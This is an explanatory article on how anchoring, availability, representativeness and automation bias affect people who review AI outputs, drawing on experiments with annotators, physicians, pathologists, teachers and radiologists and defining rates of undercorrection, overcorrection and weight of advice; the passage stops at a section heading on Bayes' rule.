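# How anchoring, availability and representativeness affect human review of AI outputs

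## What reviewers do and the shortcuts they use

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an AI system has produced, such as a document label, a medical finding, a drafted letter or a proposed change to a database. A reviewer here is anyone who labels, checks, audits or approves such output. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, reports that many guidelines and laws require this kind of oversight, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

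Reviewers rarely have time to work out every answer themselves, and doing so would cancel most of the savings from using AI. So they rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard question with an easier one. Psychologists have studied three of these since the 1970s: anchoring, availability and representativeness. All three can affect whether a reviewer catches a wrong answer or wrongly changes a correct one.

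### Labeling, auditing and approving

Annotators label the data that developers use to train and score AI systems. Often an AI system proposes a label, and the annotator confirms or changes it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people do this with company climate reports. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas figures and a line such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions along a company's value chain, such as those from business travel.) The annotator had to find the right row and year, then apply a few rules, including that the figure must cover the whole company and be in tonnes. The researchers wrote the suggestions by hand instead of using an AI, which let them decide which ones would be wrong and in what way.

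An audit assesses the overall quality of a body of outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word more broadly, for formal reviews of a model's performance and impacts or of an organization's compliance with standards, whether by insiders or an outside party. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an audit of a system that drafts physicians' replies to patients, covering 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. That was too much for anyone to read, so the team built a software tool that compares the AI's drafts with real responses developed together with health professionals. Those reference replies supplied the human judgment. An auditor without such a tool would draw a sample, say 300 conversations, mark each draft as acceptable or not, and estimate the overall error rate from those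 300.

In approval, a reviewer sees an output, such as a draft reply, a payment or a command, and must consent before it takes effect. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a simulation by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately, according to epocrates, a clinical reference service. Medical Economics reported that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error. Three quarters of the participants nonetheless found the drafts safe.

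### The four outcomes of a review

An output is either correct or wrong, and the reviewer either lets it stand or does not. "Correct" here means that the output agrees with the ground truth, the answers that developers treat as right when they train or score a system. Beck and colleagues relied on labels from a two-step process of expert annotation. Crossing the two distinctions gives four outcomes:

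| | The output is correct | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts it | Right decision | Undercorrection |
| Reviewer rejects or changes it | Overcorrection | Right decision |

Both kinds of mistake have a rate, and each rate has its own denominator:

Undercorrection = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

Overcorrection = correct outputs rejected or changed ÷ all correct outputs

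Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. The reviewer fixes 30 and lets 20 through, so undercorrection is 20/50, or 40%. The reviewer also makes 19 of the 950 correct outputs wrong, so overcorrection is 19/950, or 2%. The overcorrection rate is much lower, but it applies to nineteen times as many outputs. The 19 new errors cancel most of the 30 repairs, so the number of errors falls only from 50 to 39.

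More generally, let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *u* the undercorrection rate and *o* the overcorrection rate. If reviewers properly repair every wrong output they reject and introduce an error into every correct output they reject, the error rate after review is *pu* + (1 − *p*)*o*. Review reduces errors only when *p*(1 − *u*) exceeds (1 − *p*)*o*. In the example, these values are 0.030 and 0.019, and an overcorrection rate of about 3.2% would eliminate the gain. If the same reviewer, with the same two rates, checked a better system that was wrong in only 10 of 1,000 cases, errors would rise from 10 to about 24. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they seldom are, since a missed drug interaction matters more than a spoiled sentence.

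A single accuracy figure doesn't show most of this. The reviewer in the example handles 961 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, or 96.1%, while a reviewer who accepted everything unread would score 95%.

The formulas are easier to apply to some tasks than to others. If a faulty draft counts as accepted whenever the physician did not adequately address the error, the physicians in the Biro simulation had undercorrection rates of 65% to 75%. Overcorrection is harder to measure there, because a physician who rewords a sound reply has not necessarily made it worse.

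We also can't tell from the rates why a reviewer went wrong. Beck and colleagues planted several types of error. Annotators caught 82% of the simple slips, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of the cases where the suggestion came from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required a conceptual grasp of the annotation rules. One suggestion was correct, but recognizing this required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of annotators handled it correctly. Lack of knowledge, rather than a psychological effect, therefore seems to explain much of the undercorrection and overcorrection in that experiment. The heuristics matter most for errors that the reviewer was able to catch.

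### Anchoring, availability and representativeness

In the early 1970s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, studied how people estimate chances and quantities they cannot calculate. They compared people's intuitive answers with known facts or the rules of probability, and used the characteristic errors to infer which shortcut people had used. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) grouped the results under three heuristics.

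Anchoring is the tendency to make judgments that are too close to a value or answer seen earlier. Someone who has just read the asking price of a used car will usually value the car closer to that price than someone who has not. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from the first value and typically adjust it too little.

People who rely on availability judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A person may estimate the risk of a heart attack in middle age by recalling cases among people they know. Seeing an overturned car by the roadside makes traffic accidents seem more likely for a while.

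Representativeness means judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Tversky and Kahneman describe a man called Steve, who is shy, helpful and tidy, with a passion for detail. People judge how likely Steve is to be a librarian by how well he fits their picture of one, and give little weight to the fact that there are many more farmers than librarians. How common something is in the whole set of cases is called its base rate.

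In review, the AI's proposed answer may act as an anchor, a memorable failure may make one type of mistake seem more frequent than it is (availability), and a well-written answer in the expected format may pass for a correct one (representativeness). Researchers have tested anchoring on AI answers directly and many times. They have tested availability and representativeness much less, and part of the case for those two relies on evidence of what people do in other settings.

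### Attribute substitution

The 1974 article never defined a heuristic in general terms. Kahneman acknowledged this in his 2002 Nobel lecture and offered a definition he had worked out with the psychologist Shane Frederick. They called the process attribute substitution. When the property a person has to judge (the target attribute) is hard to assess, the person assesses a related property that comes to mind more readily and gives the result as the answer to the original question. For example, a person who has to estimate how many long-distance couples split up in their first year may instead judge how easily they can think of couples who split up quickly.

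People who do this understand the question but don't notice that they are answering a different one. The substitute is relevant to the task, easy to assess, and makes them feel confident, so little prompts them to look again. Kahneman adds that when people do notice the substitution, they modify or drop their first answer.

Small features of a situation can determine which substitute comes to mind. In a 1988 survey that Kahneman discusses, Strack, Martin and Schwarz asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The two answers were practically unrelated in that order, but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first.

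A reviewer has to decide whether an output is correct, which may mean reading a patient's chart or recomputing a figure. It is much easier to decide whether the output looks correct, or whether they remember the system recently failing at a similar task. A reviewer can answer either of these easier questions and sincerely believe they have judged correctness.

Anchoring does not fit the scheme, and Kahneman explicitly excludes it. An anchor makes one value of the target attribute easier to think of, but does not replace that attribute with another. The annotator who reads "533" is still asking what the emissions were, but with one answer already in mind. The physician who approves a draft because it reads well is answering a different question. A reminder of the original question might help the physician, but the annotator is already trying to answer it.

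People keep using shortcuts that can lead them astray mostly because the shortcuts usually work. Tversky and Kahneman called them "highly economical and usually effective" and compared them with the way people judge distance by eye. Distant objects look less sharp than near ones, so sharpness is a fair guide to distance. But people overestimate distances in poor visibility, when everything looks blurred, and underestimate them in very clear air. The cue fails in a predictable direction whenever something other than distance affects sharpness. The same holds for a reviewer's cues. If careless mistakes usually come with clumsy wording, wording is a fair guide to correctness, but not when a system writes its wrong answers as smoothly as its right ones. These errors do not average out across reviewers who use the same cue, because the second will tend to miss what the first one missed.

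Kahneman later thought the comparison left out that observers know whether the day is hazy and could allow for it, though most often they don't. An error of intuitive judgment therefore involves both an inaccurate quick impression and a failure to correct it through slower, deliberate thinking. Knowledge alone does not prevent these errors. Tversky and Kahneman found the same biases in experienced researchers when the researchers thought intuitively, and several of the severe errors persisted when participants were paid for correct answers.

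### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Anchoring, availability and representativeness are mental processes, whereas automation bias is a pattern of behavior in which people accept a machine's output, or miss what it failed to flag, without adequate checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes a standard definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers both commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alarm. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, describes an omission error in which a novice puts off reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system flagged nothing. The novice in effect accepts the lack of an alert as an output meaning that nothing is wrong.

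The article pairs this scene with a ward nurse who, after weeks of false alarms, dismisses sepsis alerts by reflex. The nurse is not checking either, but here the error is to reject alerts. If a dismissed alert is right, the result is an overcorrection.

The heuristics are only some of the causes of automation bias. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, point to people's tendency to save mental effort, their trust in systems that have been reliable, and the difficulty of verifying an output. *Deciding with the machine* attributes the bias to the perceived authority of the system. *Check the box!* describes diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a task with a machine feel less responsible for the result. Attention also matters. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed earlier experiments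 and found that automation bias affected both novices and experts, and that training and instructions did not prevent it.

Beck and colleagues tested the effect of effort directly by requiring some annotators to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to type accepted more wrong suggestions but wrongly rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical model. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators changed little, but it was only 0.75 pounds, so the result doesn't show whether a substantial reward would make annotators more careful.

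The literature does not always separate process from behavior. Mosier's definition of automation bias describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement" for vigilance, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) notes that some researchers regard anchoring as a facet of automation bias. There is good reason to distinguish the two, because either can occur without the other. A physician who clicks "send" without reading the draft shows automation bias but has made no judgment that an anchor could influence. An anchor can also shift the estimate of a reviewer who checks very carefully.

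Rosbach and colleagues measured the two separately. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 image patches, first unaided and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate shown. For automation bias, they counted the cases in which wrong advice overturned a judgment the expert had got right unaided, and found a rate of about 7%. This measure is narrower than undercorrection because it excludes cases where the AI was wrong and the expert would have been wrong anyway.

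Confirmation bias starts from the reviewer's own belief. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes it in clinicians as giving too much weight to evidence for the diagnosis they already presume and ignoring evidence against it, whereas under automation bias they accept the system's guidance and stop looking for evidence. The two can combine. Romeo and Conti cite work suggesting that people rely too much on models that agree with them and too little on models that might correct them. When a wrong output matches what the reviewer already thought, both biases lead to acceptance, and the decision alone doesn't show which one caused it. When the output contradicts the reviewer, automation bias would lead them to give way, while confirmation bias would lead them to keep their own view even if the AI is right.

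## How the AI's answer pulls a reviewer's judgment

A reviewer who disagrees with an AI can also settle on an answer between the AI's and their own. A pathologist who estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumor cells may change it to 50% after seeing the AI's estimate of 60%. This effect is called anchoring, and psychologists documented it long before the anchors came from AI systems.

### The wheel of fortune and its replications

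In the best-known anchoring experiment, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune numbered 0 to 100. The experimenters had rigged it to stop at 10 or 65. Each participant first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* quotes median estimates of 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. The wheel gave no information about the United Nations, so the participants had no good reason to let it influence their estimates.

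Anchoring has replicated in other laboratories, unlike many famous findings in psychology. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested 13 psychological effects in 36 samples with 6,344 participants in total. Four of the questions tested anchoring: the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born per day in the United States. Before answering, participants saw a number that was clearly too high or too low. For the question about births, the numbers were 50,000 and 100, according to *Ok Google*, a later study that reused the materials.

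The anchors shifted estimates on all four questions in all 36 samples. The high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by between 1.17 and 2.42 standard deviations, depending on the question. The original study reported 0.93, but that figure was an average over 15 questions and came from a different design, so the comparison is loose. Two other effects tested in the project, the influence of pictures of flags and of banknotes on political attitudes, did not replicate.

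Unlike the numbers on the wheel, these anchors were not random, which seems to matter. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which remained large after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But the effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number, when it was merely in view, or when it measured something other than what participants had to estimate. A few experimenters who made the randomness obvious, for example by rolling a die, found no anchoring.

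The wheel is a poor model of review because an AI's answer is on the same scale as the reviewer's own, the reviewer looks at it on purpose, and it usually carries some information about the truth. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experimental project with 1,968 participants, found that less informative anchors had smaller effects. Reviewers therefore work under conditions where anchoring tends to be strong, but unlike the people watching the wheel, they have a reason to give the anchor some weight.

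It is less clear whether rewards for accuracy reduce anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found signs that anchoring was weaker in studies that offered rewards or told people whether the true value lay above or below the anchor. The metastudy varied both features experimentally and found small effects or none. Its result is probably more reliable, since published studies that reward accuracy may differ from the rest in other ways.

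### Two explanations of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, known as insufficient adjustment, is that people adjust too little from the anchor. They found a similar effect when people produced the starting value themselves. People who had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median answer of 512, while people who saw the same product written from 8 down to 1 gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated.

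Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, describe a loop in which a person tests whether the anchor is a plausible answer, moves some distance away if it is not, tests again, and stops at the first value that seems plausible. Suppose a pathologist regards anything from 25% to 45% as plausible for a given image. If the AI's estimate is 60%, the pathologist adjusts down and stops at about 45%. If it is 10%, they adjust up and stop at about 25%. They leave an estimate of 40% alone because it is already plausible. On this account, the AI's answer has the most influence when the reviewer's plausible range is wide, which is when the reviewer knows least. Anything that keeps the reviewer adjusting for longer, such as more time, should weaken the effect.

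The main rival explanation is selective retrieval, which the psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed. As *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* summarizes it, an anchor makes information that agrees with it easier to retrieve. A pathologist who asks whether 60% could be right looks for dense clusters of tumor cells, finds some, and bases the estimate on those. More time might not help, because the pathologist could spend it collecting more evidence of the same kind. Looking for reasons the figure is wrong should help. Hiding the AI's number after the pathologist has seen it should do little, because they still remember the evidence they collected.

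Both processes could operate together, but tests have given neither explanation much support. Röseler and colleagues cite several failed tests of selective retrieval and consider it refuted. They then ran four preregistered studies of adjustment with 898 participants, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. If people stop adjusting too soon, those with less time should stay closer to the anchor, but they did not do so in any of the four studies.

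This refutation is weaker than the title suggests. In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a figure that was either double or half the true length. The high anchors raised estimates by an average of 1,567 kilometers compared with the low ones. One group had two minutes for a list of 30 rivers and took a median of 124 seconds, against 266 in the other group. But most people with the time limit answered only 12 to 17 of the questions, so they spent nearly as long on each river as everyone else, and they did not report feeling more hurried. Two other studies used a visual scale or quick choices between two options, and anchoring largely disappeared in them, so there was little effect for time to change. The best test was the fourth study, which used classic anchoring questions with a time limit on each one and found clear anchoring but no effect of time.

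But the metastudy's results fit both adjustment and an account based on noise in people's judgments better than they fit selective retrieval. We therefore know much more about whether anchors work than about why they work, so a remedy based on one of these explanations needs to be tested separately.

It also found that more extreme anchors had larger effects. In an older experiment, Strack and Mussweiler asked some people whether Mahatma Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, and others whether he died before or after the age of 140. Both figures were plainly impossible, but the average guesses were 50 and 67, respectively. A reviewer who rejects an AI's absurd figure must often supply another, and the rejected figure may still influence the new one.

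### Measuring the pull

Researchers who study how people use advice often ask for an estimate, show the advice, and then ask for a final estimate. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the advice that the person has moved:

Weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

A score of 0 means the advice had no effect, and a score of 1 means the person adopted it completely. Someone who first says 40, sees advice of 60 and ends at 50 has moved 10 of the 20 points and scores 0.5. If they end at 30 instead, they have moved 10 points away from the advice and score −0.5. Many researchers cut off scores below 0 or above 1, which hides people who react against the advice. If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero.

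Rosbach and colleagues used a normalized version that always lies between 0 and 1. It relies on absolute distances:

Normalized weight = |final − initial| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The two measures agree when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice. Elsewhere they can differ a great deal:

| Initial | Advice | Final | Weight of advice | Normalized weight |
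|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 60 | 30 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 60 | 70 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 40 | 50 | undefined | 0.5 |

A person who moves from 40 to 30 after seeing advice of 60 has moved away from the advice, but still gets a positive normalized weight of 0.25. In the last row, a person who initially agreed with the advice and then moved away from it gets the same normalized weight as someone who moved halfway toward it.

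When the AI's output is a label such as "benign" or "malignant", researchers usually count how often people switch to the AI's answer. Neither formula works for these labels because there are no values between them.

### Pathologists estimating tumor cells

Rosbach and colleagues did both in their tumor-cell study. Of the 28 experts, 25 were pathologists and more than half had over 15 years of experience. They gave their estimates first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI. The AI was a real cell-detection system, trained on only one of the three image collections in the study. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Besides the AI's estimate, the screen showed which cells it had detected and example images meant to explain its reasoning.

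The mean normalized weight was 0.51. A regression model that accounted for the direction of each change gave a similar result, with the final estimate roughly equal to 0.55 times the expert's own earlier estimate plus 0.44 times the AI's. Ignoring the model's constant term, an expert who first said 40 and then saw an AI estimate of 60 would settle on about 48. Rosbach and colleagues compare their result with earlier studies, in which the average weight was about 0.3 for advice from other people, 0.45 for advice from algorithms and 0.54 for general practitioners who received a computed cancer risk. Those studies did not use the normalized formula, so the regression's 0.44 is a better comparison than the 0.51.

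With the AI's help, the experts' average distance from the true percentage fell from about 14 points to 12, but the help was less useful where the estimate affects treatment. Direct DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumor cells, and it may miss a mutation if a pathologist overestimates the share. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. In 67 of the 560 judgments, an expert switched sides to agree with the AI, which corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38.

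The 7% rate of automation bias is those 38 cases divided by all 560 judgments. That total includes judgments where the AI was right and judgments where the expert had been wrong from the start. An expert could not have made this error in either situation, so the rate among judgments where it was possible must be higher than 7%.

The experts followed good advice more than bad advice. The AI's estimate had a regression weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts apparently recognized much of the bad advice but still moved their estimates toward it.

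### Anchoring or inconsistency

Every expert in the study judged the images alone first and with the AI second. If the order had been reversed, experts might have remembered the AI's figures when they worked alone. But the study had no comparison group that worked alone twice, which would have shown how much estimates change over two weeks without advice. They might change a lot, because pathologists estimate tumor cells by eye and often disagree with each other.

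Suppose an expert first estimates 40, the AI estimates 60, and the expert ignores the AI completely. Two weeks later, the expert is equally likely to say 35 or 45. The weight of advice is −0.25 for 35 and 0.25 for 45, so it averages zero, as it should. The normalized weights are 0.17 and 0.25, which average 0.21. If the first estimate were very close to the AI's, the same 5-point change would produce a normalized weight near 0.5. A mean of 0.51 could therefore considerably overstate the AI's pull.

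The regression is less vulnerable, but it has a related problem. If an expert's first estimate was a slip, their second will tend to be closer to the truth, as will the estimate of a reasonably good AI. The expert will then seem to have moved toward the AI, but would have made the same move without it. This probably inflates the weight of 0.74 for better advice, because in those cases the first estimate was by definition relatively poor. Some of the 67 switches at the 25% line may also have been ordinary wavering by experts whose first estimates were close to it.

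The weight of 0.30 for worse advice is harder to explain by a fresh look alone. In those cases the expert's first estimate was already closer to the truth than the AI's, so looking again was less likely to move it toward the AI's figure. This is the study's best evidence that the AI's estimate itself moved the experts, but it does not support a pull of one half.

### Time pressure and expertise

The experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. With the countdown, the mean normalized weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. The AI's weight in the regression rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The number of correct judgments that turned wrong was 19 of 280 both with and without the countdown. Those errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 points from the truth instead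 of 19, but with 19 cases in each group and a wide spread, chance could explain the difference.

Inconsistent estimates could also produce part of this pattern. Hurried experts were less accurate in the unaided round, with an average error of 15.3 points, compared with 13.6 for the others. If their estimates also varied more from one round to the next, their earlier estimates would predict their later ones less well, and the AI's weight would rise even if they used its answer in the same way.

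Other research on time pressure is divided. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment on predicting students' performance with AI support, in which less time meant stronger anchoring, and another on consumer prices, in which time made no difference. Röseler and colleagues found no effect of time pressure in four attempts. The metastudy did find stronger anchoring under cognitive load, when people had something else to keep in mind. The case for sparing reviewers divided attention is therefore somewhat stronger than the case for giving them longer deadlines. A countdown on each image is also artificial, because pathologists, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, usually feel rushed by the number of specimens waiting.

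More experienced experts relied less on the AI in the pathology study. Each step up a four-level scale, from under 5 years of experience to over 15, lowered the normalized weight by 0.06, for a predicted difference of 0.18 between the least and most experienced of equally confident experts. Only two participants had less than five years of experience, so the lower end of the scale is very uncertain. The metastudy also found weaker anchoring in people who felt they knew more about the subject.

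Experienced professionals can also be swayed by anchors. The textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* describes a study of trial judges, with an average of more than 15 years in the profession, whose sentencing decisions shifted with the prosecutor's demand. Selecting reviewers who resist anchors would also be hard. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analyzed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded that they could not reliably measure an individual's susceptibility. A person's score on one set of questions therefore poorly predicts how they will do on another.

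Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates gave the AI slightly less weight, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point scale, a result at the edge of statistical significance. Those who were more confident in their AI-assisted estimates had given it more weight, by 0.08 per point. Average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 with the AI's assistance, and Rosbach and colleagues suggest that this added confidence may lead people to rely more on the system. But the experts rated their confidence when they submitted each estimate, so they could just as well have moved toward the AI's answer first and then felt more certain because they agreed with it. Either way, a reviewer's confidence in a decision made with the AI's answer on the screen doesn't show that the reviewer checked the answer independently.

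### The same wrong score from a colleague or an AI

The pathology study can't show whether the experts moved toward the estimate because it came from an AI, since an estimate from a colleague might have had the same effect. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) examined this question with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a preliminary grade of 5 out of 10 and then gave the grade they thought it deserved. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system.

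The preliminary grade of 5 was always wrong. For some teachers, four of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one answer was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The teachers could work out the fair grade by counting, because they had a list showing which answers were correct. The study measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair grade, in either direction. A teacher who kept the 5 would be off by 3 points.

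| Preliminary grade of 5 | Average error, "colleague" | Average error, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they thought an AI had given it. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22% (the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by 1.38), while the raw averages differ by 0.20, or about 14%. The difference for the lenient grade was not significant, but its interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. In a model combining both scenarios, the effect of the AI label also depended on the direction of the error, which is stronger evidence for the asymmetry.

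All the teachers saw a grade of 5, so the comparison isolates the effect of attributing that grade to an AI rather than a colleague. Measuring anchoring itself would have required a group that graded the exercise without seeing the 5. The attribution had a modest effect: teachers who thought a colleague had given the 5 were 1.38 points off the correct grade of 8, and attributing it to an AI added 0.30. Anchoring may not explain the whole 1.38 points, even though finding the correct grade took only a moment's counting. Teachers may have had other reasons for not giving an 8. In comments at the end of the survey, some wrote that a grade should take account of illness, learning difficulties or a student's family circumstances.

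To find out why, Goulas and colleagues asked the teachers what they thought of the grader. They calculate that beliefs about its ability account for about 73% of the effect on harsh grades, and beliefs about its responsibility for about 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the two beliefs overlap and the researchers analyzed them separately. They interpret the results to mean that teachers took a strict AI to be a competent one. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the teachers answered after grading and some may have been justifying what they had just done. The article is also inconsistent on this point, since it reports elsewhere that teachers rated the supposed AI as less able than the human colleague in both scenarios.

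The label clearly affected harsh grades among teachers under 51, those with a master's degree or doctorate, humanities teachers and those who considered themselves good with technology. The effect was small and not significant among older teachers, science teachers and those less confident with technology. The differences between some of these groups could be due to chance, and the effect did not vary significantly with years of teaching. Even so, these results don't support choosing reviewers for their ease with technology.

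### Radiologists and AI suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can affect specialists. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed an AI had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions and made some of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced did so about 82% and 46% of the time. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

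These figures compare images that had right suggestions with images that had wrong ones. They don't include the same radiologists' unaided answers, so we can't calculate a weight of advice from them. We also can't use the experiment to work out how often a working AI would mislead anyone, because that depends partly on how often the AI is wrong.

More recent work in radiology describes a different failure, in which radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight rather than too much. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions for some cases and, for others, additional case information that the AI did not have. The additional information improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the predictions did not.

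This is compatible with the mammography result, because a radiologist can move toward a wrong suggestion and still, over many cases, move less than the AI's record would justify. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent. The two are often not independent, because both draw on the same image and the same shadow may have misled both the radiologist and the AI.

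## When following the AI is an error and when it is sound

An AI's answer usually carries information, unlike the number on the wheel of fortune, so a reviewer who moves toward it may be right to do so. Whether the movement shows a bias therefore depends on how far the reviewer should have moved.

### Two experiments with a misleading accuracy figure

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, induced anchoring and then tried to weaken it. In their first experiment, 47 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, based on ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. They practiced on 15 students, and after each one they saw the correct answer and a simple statistical model's prediction. The researchers told them that this AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases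 on which that was true. On the full test set, it was only 66.5% accurate.

The test covered 36 students, this time with the AI's prediction on the screen from the start. The researchers reversed eight correct predictions, so the predictions the workers saw were only 58.3% accurate. Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. They disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions only about 10% of the time, whatever the time limit. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that more time helps people adjust away from the AI's answer. The evidence is thin, since each worker saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit, and the 95% interval for the effect of one extra second runs from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points.

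The second experiment, with 479 workers, gave people an advantage over the AI because they still saw all ten facts, while the new model used only seven. The model was right in about 60% of the 40 test cases, but the workers again learned during practice that it was 85% accurate. One group worked without the AI. The other four saw its predictions under different time rules, including one that allowed 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high.

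| Group | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with its confidence shown as "low" or "high" | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Lack of time does not explain the gap in the last column, because workers in the bottom two groups also had 25 seconds for those cases, like the people working alone. The AI's wrong answers clearly led people away from correct ones, but its right answers helped about as much, and overall accuracy was nearly the same in every group.

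### Collins's objection and some replies

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, argues that these workers behaved reasonably. The researchers had told them that the AI was 85% accurate, and the practice cases confirmed it. The only way to avoid every error the AI causes is to ignore it, which also means losing its help when it is right.

Rastogi and colleagues' own model makes the objection more precise. For a yes/no question with both answers equally likely beforehand, a simplified version is:

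Final odds = odds from the reviewer's own evidence × (odds from the AI's answer)^β

An AI that is right 85% of the time gives odds of 0.85 to 0.15, or about 5.7, in favor of its answer. One that is right 60% of the time gives odds of 1.5. A reviewer who weighs the answer correctly has a β of 1, and an anchored reviewer has a β above 1. But the experiments measured only how often people agreed with the AI, which can't separate anchoring from trust in the 85% figure. A worker who believes that figure and has a β of 1 multiplies the odds by 5.7. A worker who knows the true figure is 60% but has a β of 4.3 does the same, because 1.5 to the power of 4.3 is about 5.7. Both would agree with the AI equally often, and the researchers had given everyone good reason to believe the 85% figure and weigh it correctly.

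Collins also doubts that the effect of time shows people adjusting from an anchor. Participants may instead have followed the AI unless they saw a clear reason not to, and finding such a reason among ten facts takes time. He adds that the researchers did not preregister the study or publish the data.

Rastogi and colleagues could reply that stated accuracy is also often wrong in practice, because a system may be used on cases unlike those its developers tested it on. A reviewer who trusts an outdated figure lets through the same errors as a biased reviewer, but training that reviewer to resist anchors would not help, because someone has to correct the figure itself.

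The group that saw the AI's confidence is harder for Collins to explain. The AI was right in about 70% of the high-confidence cases, which implies about 50% of the low-confidence ones, no better than chance. When the AI was wrong in a low-confidence case, people who saw the word "low" still did 18 points worse than people working alone. But nobody had told them how accurate the AI was in those cases, and an AI with an 85% record might still be fairly good in low-confidence cases. Collins is therefore right that the experiments don't establish a bias. Rosbach and colleagues' study provides better evidence, because its pathologists used a real system and still seem to have moved toward its worse estimates.

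### What Bayes' rule recommends

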